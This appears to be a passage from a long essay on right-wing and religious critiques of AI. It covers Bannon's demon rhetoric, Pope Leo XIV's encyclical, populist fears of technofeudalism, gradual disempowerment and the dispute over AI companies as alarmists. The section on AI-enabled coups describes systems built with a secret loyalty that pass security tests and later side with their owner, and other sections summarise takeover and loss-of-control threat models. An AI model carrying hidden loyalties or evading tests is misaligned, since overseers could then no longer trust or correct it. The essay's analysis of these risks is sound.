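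The religious argument depends largely on the builder's motive. An engineer who wants to cure cancer and expects to die at 80 is not seeking immortality. To condemn her work too, a believer has to argue that only God may make a mind greater than the human one, whatever the purpose. Few of the argument's best-known American advocates say so consistently.

### Bannon, Allen and Bovard

Steve Bannon uses the strongest language. "We are summoning the demon in a very primal way," he told Jon Stokes, a technology writer and AI entrepreneur, for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026). Bannon said the Holy Spirit is what makes people resemble God, "and now this is man doing it". Salon traces the demon phrase to a 2014 remark by Elon Musk, whom Bannon dismisses as a transhumanist. Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA* quotes Bannon defining a transhumanist as someone who sees Homo sapiens on this side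 of the singularity and "Homo sapien-plus" on the other.

It is unclear how literally Bannon means all this. Joe Allen, who covers the subject for Bannon's programme, told Salon that Bannon was not being literal when he called the heads of AI companies the four horsemen of the apocalypse. But Allen thought Bannon was speaking fairly literally, more so than Allen himself would be, when he called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit. That is a grave charge for a Christian to make, because in the Gospels Jesus describes blasphemy against the Spirit as the one sin that God will not forgive.

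Bannon's policy is much milder than his theology. In 2025 he made three different demands on air, saying that AI "must be stopped, slowed down and put in the control of humans", according to Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI*. By September 2026 he was telling NPR that the technology had "some real upsides" and that Washington needed time to set up a regulator, perhaps on the model of the Atomic Energy Commission (*Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI*, 2026). A licensing agency is a sensible answer to a dangerous technology, but it could approve work that the religious argument condemns as blasphemy.

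He could be consistent if he wanted to ban superintelligence and the merger of people with machines, and to regulate everything else. His signature on the 2025 superintelligence statement only partly fits that reading, because the statement would lift its ban if scientists and the public were satisfied, and scientific agreement should not matter to someone who thinks superintelligence is blasphemous.

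Allen's version of the argument is about idolatry. In *Dark Aeon* (2023) he defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) repeats the phrase in its own warning of extinction or dystopia. The publisher's description on Hoopla, a library lending service, quotes Allen as saying that the merger so far consists of billions of people using smartphones, and that they will later wire their brains to AI. He writes of "good people constructing a digital abomination", so his argument does not require the builders to be wicked.

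Allen (2024), in *Techno-Religion Will Snare the Unbeliever*, predicted that the cults around AI would grow into full religions as the systems improved. Dissenters could refuse to bow, as early Christians refused to worship the emperor, but he warned that this might not change who held power. He took the same message to First Baptist Church in Dallas in March 2026. *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* (Gold, 2026) reports that Allen told several hundred parishioners he objected to people treating AI as a god that knows better than they do what is good and true, not to modern technology as such.

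This complaint does not depend on how capable the machine is, because people could worship a mediocre chatbot. That makes it hard to refute with technical arguments, but also a weak reason for banning superintelligence in particular. Allen connects the complaint to superintelligence through the people building it. In a talk in Nashville, covered in Blaze Media's *'The Emperor vs. the Twink'*, he argued that Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI present themselves as rivals but are working toward the same future, in which people either merge with machines or fall behind. He noted that both men back companies that aim to connect brains to computers.

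Bovard worries less about extinction than about the chatbots people already use. She told Stokes that a materialist, who thinks nothing exists beyond the physical world, could never understand "the portals that you could be opening". She said Catholic and Orthodox Christians have kept a sense of thin places between people and either the divine or evil. In her view, Silicon Valley's leaders have no such sense, so they would not think to ask what might come through. When she calls transhumanism an existential threat, she means that it threatens human dignity, whereas researchers use "existential" for threats to survival.

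Families are now suing AI companies over harm that they say chatbots encouraged. Bovard could see an evil influence at work in such a case. An engineer would look for the cause in the human writing the model learned from, and in training that rewarded it for pleasing the user. Both explanations fit the same transcript. But if the developer retrained the model and the harmful replies stopped, the engineer would consider the problem solved, while someone who shared Bovard's fear might suspect that the influence had only become subtler.

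### Magnifica humanitas

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), the most authoritative text that religious critics of AI have. It is his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, and nearly all of its roughly 42,000 words are about AI. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* explains that he took his papal name partly from Leo XIII, who had addressed the Industrial Revolution in an encyclical.

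Pope Leo draws on two building projects in the Bible: the tower of Babel, which was meant to reach heaven, and Nehemiah's rebuilding of the ruined walls of Jerusalem. He asks the builders of AI to choose between them, according to *'The Grand Humbling'* in the admiring newsletter Letters from Leo. Since Nehemiah was also a builder, the comparison does not make building itself a sin. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press commentary, reports his view that governments and institutions could help to make AI "an instrument of growth, justice, and fraternity". He also warns that AI is taking people's jobs, weakening their judgement and making lethal decisions that belong to humans.

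Leo is close to the American critics on transhumanism. *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* (Meaney, 2026) stresses the passage in which he rejects an "enhanced and almost disembodied humanity". Meaney writes that transhumanists would overcome weakness with technology, while the church points to a God who took on human weakness himself.

Pope Leo disagrees with the Americans about the remedy and about the nation. Matthew Walther, editor of the Catholic magazine The Lamp, accepts the comparison with Babel but complains that the pope missed its moral, which is "Don't build it!" Walther calls AI "unambiguously evil". Of the Americans discussed here, he comes closest to the full argument's conclusion, though he applies it to AI in general, not only to superintelligence.

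Vice President JD Vance also praised the encyclical, calling it "very profound", although Leo devotes a section to accelerationist rhetoric and to the idea that AI safety holds back national greatness. Vance had warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Bovard wants America to stay ahead of its adversaries in AI, and Bannon wants to shut China out. Leo, by contrast, writes for a church whose members mostly live in the Global South. In *Babel Bots*, hosts at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, asked whether Leo had anything to offer beyond "managerial, transnational solutions".

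Leo's tone also disappointed some conservatives. Raymond Arroyo, a Fox News contributor and Catholic broadcaster, complained that the encyclical rarely mentions sin. Yuval Levin of the American Enterprise Institute, a Jewish conservative who admired much of it, thought Leo alluded to idolatry without naming the idol. Blaze Media's *It's not easy being pope* was more sympathetic and found the encyclical conciliatory toward some of the technologists.

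Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, made the criticism that bears most directly on superintelligence. He thinks people face a "grand humbling" because they are building machines that will surpass them at the kinds of thinking they prize most. In his view, Pope Leo avoids this by insisting that AI cannot "really" do one thing or another. Letters from Leo replies that most of the encyclical addresses the very questions of human meaning that Ball accuses the pope of dodging. Even if Ball misreads Leo, he has found a weakness in much religious writing about AI. Anyone who defends human dignity by listing what machines cannot do must shorten the list whenever machines improve. Arguing that human worth never depended on ability avoids this problem.

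### A safe superintelligence that abolishes ageing

Believers and safety researchers agree on more than their vocabularies suggest. Bannon told Stokes, "You can't unwind this," and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets no second try. Bannon supported his claim of irreversibility with technologists' predictions that AI will soon make all the decisions. Both groups also distrust AI developers. Researchers say that companies do not understand the systems they are making, and Leo agrees that developers have "only a limited understanding of their actual functioning". Bannon instead distrusts developers' character, and said in 2025 that the people building AI were after money, power and "eternal life".

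In the religious argument, the danger comes from the builders' pride or from an evil that they let in, whereas in the standard argument for loss of control, even kind and humble engineers could end up with a system whose goals they never intended.

Suppose engineers solve alignment and build a superintelligence that does exactly what people want. People ask it to end ageing. It succeeds, nobody is harmed, and anyone can decline the treatment.

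The standard argument gives no further reason to oppose this machine, which has no unintended goal that would lead it to deceive anyone or resist being switched off. A researcher might still ask whose wishes it follows, or worry about passive loss of control, but these concerns are different from the fear that the machine would kill everyone. Many researchers would welcome the result. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience, is also one of the three leading transhumanists Bentz named.

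Alignment researchers try to make a machine do what people want. A Christian who takes original sin seriously is at least as worried that people don't want what they ought to. For that believer, a machine that does exactly what people want may be worse than one that does not, because it would put enormous power behind whatever is wrong with human desires.

The case against ending old age is harder to make than it looks, however. Christians run hospitals, and few of them think replacing a worn-out hip usurps God's place. Paul calls death an enemy. Church Life Journal's *Transhumanism's Exploitation of the Basic Human Need for Radical Transformation* acknowledges a "striking parallel" between Paul's longing to be rid of a dying body and the transhumanists', but finds that they differ in where they look for rescue, since Christians look to Christ to transform the body. First Things' *Transhuman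 Transcendence* asks whether the body's limits are an unfortunate fact to be overcome or part of the embodied life that God in Genesis calls "very good". Anyone who gives the second answer has to explain why medicine may extend life by ten years but not by a thousand.

Bostrom has argued that technology has already greatly extended human powers without taking away anyone's dignity, and that becoming posthuman need not do so either. *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"*, in First Things, answers that the comparison fails because our ancestors were fully human however primitive their tools. But this reply supports Bostrom's case. If a cave painter and an astronaut are equally human, an ageless person could be fully human too. The claim that humans are made in God's image also supports it, since worth that never depended on the body's powers cannot disappear when the body improves. The believer's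 objection therefore has to rest on the wrong of usurping God's role, and on the spiritual harm of a life in which people no longer expect to need God. In *Two Drinks with. . . Steve Bannon's 'Transhumanist Editor'* (Weiss 2026), Allen jokes about a politician who takes a longevity injection, turns Luddite and lives forever to shut down the economy.

The believers would disagree if people asked the same obedient machine only to cure childhood leukaemia and never to lengthen anyone's natural life. Bovard supports AI in healthcare and might accept the cure, provided the machine remained a tool. Walther would still refuse to build the machine. Bannon's complaint that "this is man doing it" suggests he would refuse too, but his talk of upsides suggests otherwise.

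The religious and safety arguments support the same policy only while alignment remains unsolved. Geoffrey Miller, the agnostic psychologist who called AI developers apostates, wrote in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference* that he might look for ways to raise awareness of AI safety among the world's 2.5 billion Christians. Those he persuades on religious grounds may still object to superintelligence after engineers say they have solved alignment.

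### Objections from the right

Stokes is a Christian who believes in supernatural evil, but he doubts that superintelligence is coming. Talk of demons in AI reminds him of boys frightening each other with ghost stories around a campfire. His doubt is a forecast about engineering, and he earns his living building AI tools, though neither fact makes him wrong. A believer can answer that the attempt itself is a sin, since the builders of Babel in Genesis are guilty even though they never finish the tower. That answer supports the charge of usurpation even if superintelligence never comes, but Bannon's further claim that the step cannot be undone applies only if it is actually built.

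Stokes does accept part of Bovard's fear, but he explains it in technical terms. A model's latent space is its internal map of everything it might produce, and training gradually brings order to this map. Early image generators had too little order, so they drew people with melting faces and branching fingers. Stokes thinks that newer models still contain disordered regions, where a user may find text that feeds depression or delusions of grandeur, and that some of the human writing they learned from is itself dark. He calls such regions demonic "in a meaningful sense". Unlike Bovard, however, he is describing the model's output, not a being that might be behind it.

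Other believers welcome AI as a tool. Jay Richards, a conservative Christian writer, called transhumanism "anti-human" in a lecture reported by Mind Matters (2023). But he warned against rejecting every technology that transhumanists like, and said AI could do good. Bovard largely agrees. She told the 2025 conference that conservatives should not "cower in a Luddite crouch", and she distinguishes AI that helps people with their own work from AI that replaces their knowledge, craft or relationships.

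Allen's answer, given in Dallas, is that AI "uses you". The distinction between tool and substitute is still useful for judging conduct. A priest might use a chatbot to check the Greek in a sermon, while a parishioner might confess to the same chatbot. Only the second use troubles Bovard, but both involve the same machine, so her distinction gives no reason to forbid building it. The distinction is also of little help with superintelligence, which would be hard to call a tool if it outmatched its users in nearly everything and acted for itself.

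The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia* argues that conservatives have been looking for an enemy to replace communism, and that Senator Josh Hawley and others have settled on transhumanism, a fringe notion, because it makes populism sound respectable. The essay describes rich men who try to live forever as a mostly harmless joke, and says automation could free the country from its dependence on migrant labour. It also complains that the word "transhumanism" covers too much. That complaint has merit, because Bovard defines transhumanism as the belief that technology can enhance human capacities beyond their current limits, a definition broad enough to include the inventor of the telescope.

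The reply is that a fringe belief matters more when its holders run large companies. According to Blaze Media's report of the Nashville talk, Musk speaks openly of putting AI interfaces into the skulls of hundreds of millions of healthy people. The writer in The American Conservative would accept basic rules to stop something like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He therefore takes loss of control more seriously than transhumanism.

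Some believers regard alarm about AI as a lack of faith, reasoning that if God has a plan for history, he will not let a machine end it early. On Shapira's podcast, Randan Steinhauser, who is Catholic, drew the opposite conclusion from her faith, saying that believers who know of the danger have a moral obligation to "stand up and fight for humanity". Even if God will prevent extinction, he may still allow terrible losses, since he did not prevent the Black Death. Trust that God will prevent extinction also does not answer the argument from usurpation, which does not depend on anybody dying. The story of Babel does not excuse the builders just because God stopped them.

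### What the demon metaphor gets right and wrong

Musk's original joke was about control. Speaking at MIT in October 2014, he compared AI developers to the man in old stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon he summons. The comparison now applies to Musk too, since he later founded an AI company. It describes the alignment problem fairly accurately. The summoner wants a service from something stronger than he is, whose mind he did not design and does not understand, and he can't test his precautions until the demon has arrived.

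The metaphor of summoning a demon misleads by suggesting that the AI would hate the people who made it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that it would kill people because it had another use for their atoms. Someone who expects a demon will watch for hostility, but a polite, helpful system with a badly specified goal would show none. The metaphor also suggests that the only sensible course is never to build the AI, since nobody can reform a demon, whereas researchers hope to find and correct a mistaken goal.

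If the image is taken literally, no evidence can count against it. *AI Companies Just Admitted They are 'Evil'*, from the fringe newsletter The Wise Wolf, states that AI is a demon speaking through silicon and that the developers know it. When Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic admit that they do not understand how their models work, the newsletter treats the admission as part of a cover-up. Bannon and Bovard do not go that far.

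In Dallas, Allen showed a slide of a different monster, the shoggoth, with the faces of AI executives pasted onto its tentacles. The shoggoth is a shapeless creature from a story by H. P. Lovecraft, and AI researchers had already adopted it as a joke about how little they understand their models. In the story, the shoggoths' makers bred them as servants for heavy labour and then lost control of them. The shoggoth is closer than a demon to what the researchers fear, because its makers created the danger themselves.

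## The argument that AI will put a few people in charge of everyone else

Many populists think AI could ruin the country without ever disobeying anyone, because they distrust the people who would be giving it orders. Their argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary people can govern themselves partly because the powerful depend on them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can withhold their money, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
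2. AI and robots will take over most of this work, so the powerful will stop depending on ordinary people.
3. The few people who own the AI answer to nobody.
4. Once the owners have most of the wealth and the means to watch everyone, the public will find it very hard to take power back.

They conclude that the catastrophe will be political, and that it could come before any machine rebels.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts the first premise. In an interview that Blaze Media quotes, he said that the balance of power in a democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". He also dislikes what the third premise describes, and told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. "Answer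 to nobody" is an exaggeration, since people can sue AI companies and legislators can regulate them. But at the time of the CBS interview, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test their models for safety.

### Hawley and the common man

In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference on 4 September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley said that every major product of the technology industry in the past 20 years had transferred power "from us to them", and that AI would entrench the people who already had the most. He counted 3.5 million truckers and twice as many people driving for companies like Uber, and predicted that self-driving vehicles would put them all out of work "near instantly" and that factory, fast-food and bank workers would follow. He asked whether the promised new jobs would be sweeping floors at a data centre.

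For Hawley, a man who can't find work is not free, because he can't support a family or live independently, and a government cheque would not make up for that. Hawley wanted to reserve most jobs for people, and said only humans should drive, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. In June 2026 he spoke at a closed convention in Las Vegas to the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers. He told them "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

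Hawley gave no evidence that the jobs would vanish "near instantly". He also predicted a caste system in which genetically modified "perfect" humans rule over imperfect ones. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! singled out this warning for attack. Unemployment alone would not produce genetic castes, which would also require safe genetic enhancement that only the rich could buy. The argument about bargaining power is stronger without the caste prediction.

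Steve Bannon's term "technofeudalism" likens the owners of AI to medieval lords. A feudal lord owned the land, set the terms on which peasants farmed it, and often judged their disputes. Populists fear that technology companies will have similar power over people who depend on them to work, communicate and pay. Joe Allen, in Joebot's *Homo Deus*, lists what one man, Elon Musk, owns or has invested in: AI, robots, cars, brain implants, satellites and a social network.

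If the argument's second premise is right, however, "feudalism" is too mild a word. Medieval lords needed peasants to bring in the harvest, so those who survived the Black Death could demand better pay. An owner whose machines did all the work would have no reason to bargain.

### Jobs, surveillance and data centres

Three popular conservative broadcasters made parts of this argument in May and June 2026, in clips that Media Matters collected in *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* (2026).

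Matt Walsh of The Daily Wire worries about job losses and about surveillance by both the government and tech companies. He asked what good it would do to beat China if Americans ended up impoverished and "bureaucrats and Big Tech oligarchs" could track them at every hour.

Tucker Carlson complained that nobody had tried to explain how AI would benefit ordinary people. He said developers were telling the public that AI would end human autonomy and jobs, leaving "a slave state run by machines". Two days later he criticised Trump for encouraging data centres, which he said would help the government spy on Americans. In 2023 he had worried mainly that chatbots would lie for political effect.

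Megyn Kelly said that too few people were discussing the "existential threat" AI could pose to human life, and that AI could eliminate "all of our children's livelihoods". In June she proposed that the American public "should have a piece of it". Unlike Hawley, she seemed to think a share of the profits would partly make up for the lost work.

Data centres give this argument a local target, because voters can stop a company from building in their county even though they can't stop it from training a model. Hawley used this in a Free Press article about Festus, Missouri. According to a summary of the article in Chicago's Morning Answer, *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, the town's council approved a six-billion-dollar data centre, and voters then removed every incumbent who had supported it. The story suits Hawley's purpose, but it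 also shows that people in Festus still had plenty of political power.

Some of the complaints about data centres are weak. Bannon often says that they drain aquifers, but Jon Stokes, who interviewed him for Blaze Media, puts their share of American freshwater consumption at about 0.2 per cent. They used more than 4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024, which Stokes considers a real concern. He thinks populists raise such issues mainly to weaken the billionaires' hold on power. People who fear superintelligence do not always oppose data centres. Glenn Beck, who signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, told listeners in June that people who simply opposed data centres were wrong.

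The surveillance complaint is more closely connected to the argument about power. Governments could already collect phone records and camera footage, but they needed people to review them. AI could do that work without employees who might leak a file or warn a neighbour.

### The factory closures

Populists often see AI as a repeat of globalisation. American manufacturers moved production to Mexico and China, and leaders of both parties promised that cheaper goods and new jobs would make up for the factory closures. Shoppers everywhere benefited from lower prices, but the promised jobs never came to many factory towns. On this view, a policy can enrich the country while ruining places that have no power to demand a share of the gains.

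Stokes writes that America is still living with the damage from offshoring and automation, and is not ready for a second wave among office workers. His own start-up no longer hires software developers below the most senior grades, because AI does the work of whole teams of juniors. Even so, he doubts that AI will take all jobs within three to five years. He points out that executives profit from predicting this, since the market for a product that can replace every worker is the whole world's labour market.

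AI differs from the factory closures because a company that moved its factory abroad still needed workers, who could eventually ask for higher wages. A company that automated the factory completely would not need workers anywhere. But the closures also count against the populists' argument. The factory towns lost their jobs but kept their votes, and in 2016 they helped elect Donald Trump. People who had lost economic power gained political influence, which should not happen if self-government depends on bargaining power at work. Populists can answer that the country still needed most of its citizens to work, even if it no longer needed the workers in those towns.

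### Gradual disempowerment

Safety researchers have developed a more general version of the argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden leap in AI or machines plotting against people.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and deciding what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its workers and keep them healthy, even if its rulers care nothing for them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

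AI could remove institutions' dependence on people one job at a time. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to a faster rival that didn't. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, so consumers would have less influence over what it produces. The state would come to rely on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. Machines would replace police and soldiers, so rulers would no longer have to fear that their own forces might refuse an order.

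Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. In the milder outcome, people are wealthy and comfortable but decide very little. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them, and humanity could die out.

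The researchers describe the same mechanism as the populists but disagree about who ends up in charge. Populists expect the owners of AI to rule, while Kulveit and colleagues think the owners may lose control too, as markets become too fast and complicated for any human to follow. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Hawley's tech barons want to rule in the common man's place, but in the researchers' account even well-meaning executives hand over decisions to AI because their competitors do.

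The researchers also give a reason to doubt Kelly's remedy. If people live on a share of AI profits that the state hands out, the state could threaten to cut off the payments. People would have nothing to withhold in return, because the state would no longer depend on them.

Norway is a difficult case for this part of the theory. It has enormous oil wealth and remains a healthy democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were strong before it found the oil. Other rich democracies might likewise keep their institutions when AI funds the state. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost no one's work or taxes.

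*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume technical progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose their influence. But if millions of people lost their jobs, they might strike, riot or vote for a halt long before they became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI could also help governments predict and suppress unrest, and that countries that hold back may fall behind. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence.

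### AI-enabled coups

A small group could also seize power deliberately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit, analysed this danger in 2025. Overthrowing a government has always required soldiers to take the capital, officials to carry on the administration, and engineers to keep the electricity on. Many coups fail because too few of these people cooperate. AI could make their help unnecessary, even in an established democracy.

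Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A president or general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to himself into its systems, so that military robots would pass every security test and later take his side. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use those systems' superhuman skill at hacking, strategy and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

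How soon this matters depends on how much work AI takes over. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, government and private sector within 20 years. That is a guess, but the plotters of a coup would have to replace far fewer people, only those whose refusal could stop them.

Gradual disempowerment and an AI-enabled coup both depend on the powerful no longer needing other people's cooperation. They differ in speed and intent, which affects the remedy. Davidson and his colleagues can recommend fairly specific precautions against a coup: audits for secret loyalties, rules about what AI may do for officials, access to the best systems for more than one group, and several independent suppliers for the government. These would make a conspiracy harder but would do little for a trucker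 whose employer has legally bought a self-driving truck.

### Three companies with perfectly obedient AI

Suppose three companies own all the most capable AI systems, and each one does exactly what its owners ask. These systems are aligned in the narrow sense, so the standard argument for loss of control does not apply, just as it did not apply to the obedient machine that ended ageing.

Hawley and Bannon would still see a disaster, because three boards of directors would control most of the country's work. Kulveit and colleagues would agree that something had gone badly wrong, since they argue that society can drift away from human interests "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

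Davidson and his colleagues see perfect obedience as part of the danger, because a perfectly obedient robot would fire on protesters if ordered to, whereas a human soldier might refuse. They want AI to refuse orders that would help someone seize power illegally, even when those orders come from its owners. Many populists, who want AI to remain a tool, would have to accept one that sometimes refuses orders or find another safeguard against whoever controls it.

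Three AI companies are safer than one, because an owner who attempted a coup would face two others with comparable AI. Competition would also hold down prices. But it would not help a worker whose job all three could do more cheaply, and it might push each company to hand more decisions to its AI sooner.

A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it is to decide when AI should refuse. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not agree to a Pentagon contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain threat, and Anthropic sued. A defence official complained about depending on a supplier that wanted to impose its policy preferences in the middle of an operation. Walsh and Carlson have reason to welcome Anthropic's refusal as a limit on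 government surveillance, but also to worry that a private company was overruling an elected government, as someone afraid of technofeudalism might see it.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies began to argue openly about who should make decisions once superintelligence exists. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was a terrible sales pitch to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

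Three days later Axios reported that these executives were resisting a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some employees associated with Amodei think people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios also described an old Anthropic slide that had come out in litigation. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that the slide presented the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

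Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to attribute this view to him. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his answer. Advocates of autocracy have always claimed that it makes better decisions than democracy, he wrote, and even if they were right, people should not trade self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. But he thinks more automation of specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, would often save lives.

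The Straits Times notes that he did not address some of his earlier remarks. In February he had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which fits his distinction if he meant tasks like surgery. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around. That fits less well, though he may not have been recommending it.

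Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the distinction would last. Assessing taxes, drafting a regulation and deciding whom the police should investigate are all specific tasks. A government could automate each of them for good reasons and end up with elected officials who approve decisions they no longer understand. Amodei has, however, suggested that companies might slow or pause some deployments to give workers time to adapt, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*.

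Wang also wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, as Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'*. If he believes that, it is hard to see how Meta could build such a system without the handover he opposes. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Musk reposted Amodei's statement with the word "Interesting".

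The dispute raised a question close to Bannon's about who controls the country. Conservative commentators had been complaining for months that executives treat the outcome as settled. In July, PJ Media's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Is a Choice, Not an Inevitability* (2026) mocked them for announcing the end of most jobs and then insisting that nobody could stop it. The essay cites Altman's proposal to tax companies and land and pay the proceeds to every citizen, but objects that a small class would still own the productive economy while everyone else would receive a dividend on terms set by politicians.

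None of the three executives proposed letting the public decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects from outside the right that a legitimate democratic process would begin with that choice. Amodei had told CBS in September that he favoured some form of joint oversight by several elected governments. That is unlikely to reassure populists who distrust international bodies.

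### Would government control be any safer?

Free-market conservatives share many of Hawley's worries but not his confidence in government. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chicago's Morning Answer that Hawley, like Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, likes big government when he gets to run it. She asked why officials who ran up $40 trillion of debt would manage AI better than the market. She also thinks companies already have good reasons to be careful, because their executives could hardly enjoy their yachts if civilisation collapsed.

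Her point about yachts is a good answer to the fear that AI will kill everyone, because the owners would die too, but a poor answer to the fear of technofeudalism, in which the owners would prosper.

Ben Shapiro, a co-founder of The Daily Wire, argues that AI will raise productivity and so lower prices. Melugin adds that even half a percentage point of extra growth would help keep Social Security and Medicare solvent. They may well be right, and the populists tend to overlook how much cheaper goods would help the poor. But lower prices do not restore bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could lose their influence during an economic boom, which would make the loss harder to notice. Greg Gutfeld of Fox News disputes an earlier step in the populist argument. He predicts that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys. If he is right, and the new jobs give workers as much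 leverage as the old ones, the argument's second premise is false.

The strongest objection to Hawley's position is that moving control of AI from companies to the state might not disperse power. The state already has the army, the police and the power to tax, so a government that also ran the most capable AI would be better placed than any company to stage a coup. Reason makes a similar case from a libertarian position and recommends training AI models to respect liberty, so that they would refuse anyone's order to spy on citizens. Someone would still have to decide what the models learn, and the companies currently make that decision.

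Hawley's proposals would shift power in different directions. Federal inspection of the most advanced models would give Washington more power. Letting people sue companies that use their data, and letting states pass their own laws, would spread power among juries, judges and 50 legislatures. Reserving jobs for humans would protect workers' bargaining power most directly, since truckers who can't legally be replaced by machines can still strike. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more money such a rule costs, the harder companies will try to get around it, and that countries without the rule may grow richer and stronger.

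## The argument that the warnings are false or self-serving

President Trump and many of his allies reject warnings that AI could cause human extinction and distrust the people who give them. They say AI will not wipe out humanity, so the warnings are a hoax. They also say that the companies issuing the warnings want regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the businesses they are supposed to restrain, and that a network of effective altruists coordinates the alarm. They often make all three claims in the same post or broadcast.

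Each claim could be true without the others. A company can profit from warning about a real danger, and people in a network can coordinate a warning that all of them sincerely believe. The claims also conflict. Anyone who alleges regulatory capture assumes that regulation would make Anthropic or OpenAI richer. But *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy. If the rules would bankrupt the companies, it is hard to see how asking for them is self-serving.

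### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen made the charge of regulatory capture in June 2023, before it became famous, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's analogy of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol ruined lives, and bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI vendors and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He added that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities and activist groups pay them to raise the alarm.

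Andreessen expected the bootleggers to win. His example was the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which he said left the biggest banks bigger. He has a financial interest too, since he invests in the start-ups that similar rules for AI would hurt.

Vice President Vance said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied on X to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of the systems he was helping to build. Sacks said the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

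Yandle's idea helps explain why some rules pass and outlast their usefulness, but it does not show whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

### The dispute of September 2026

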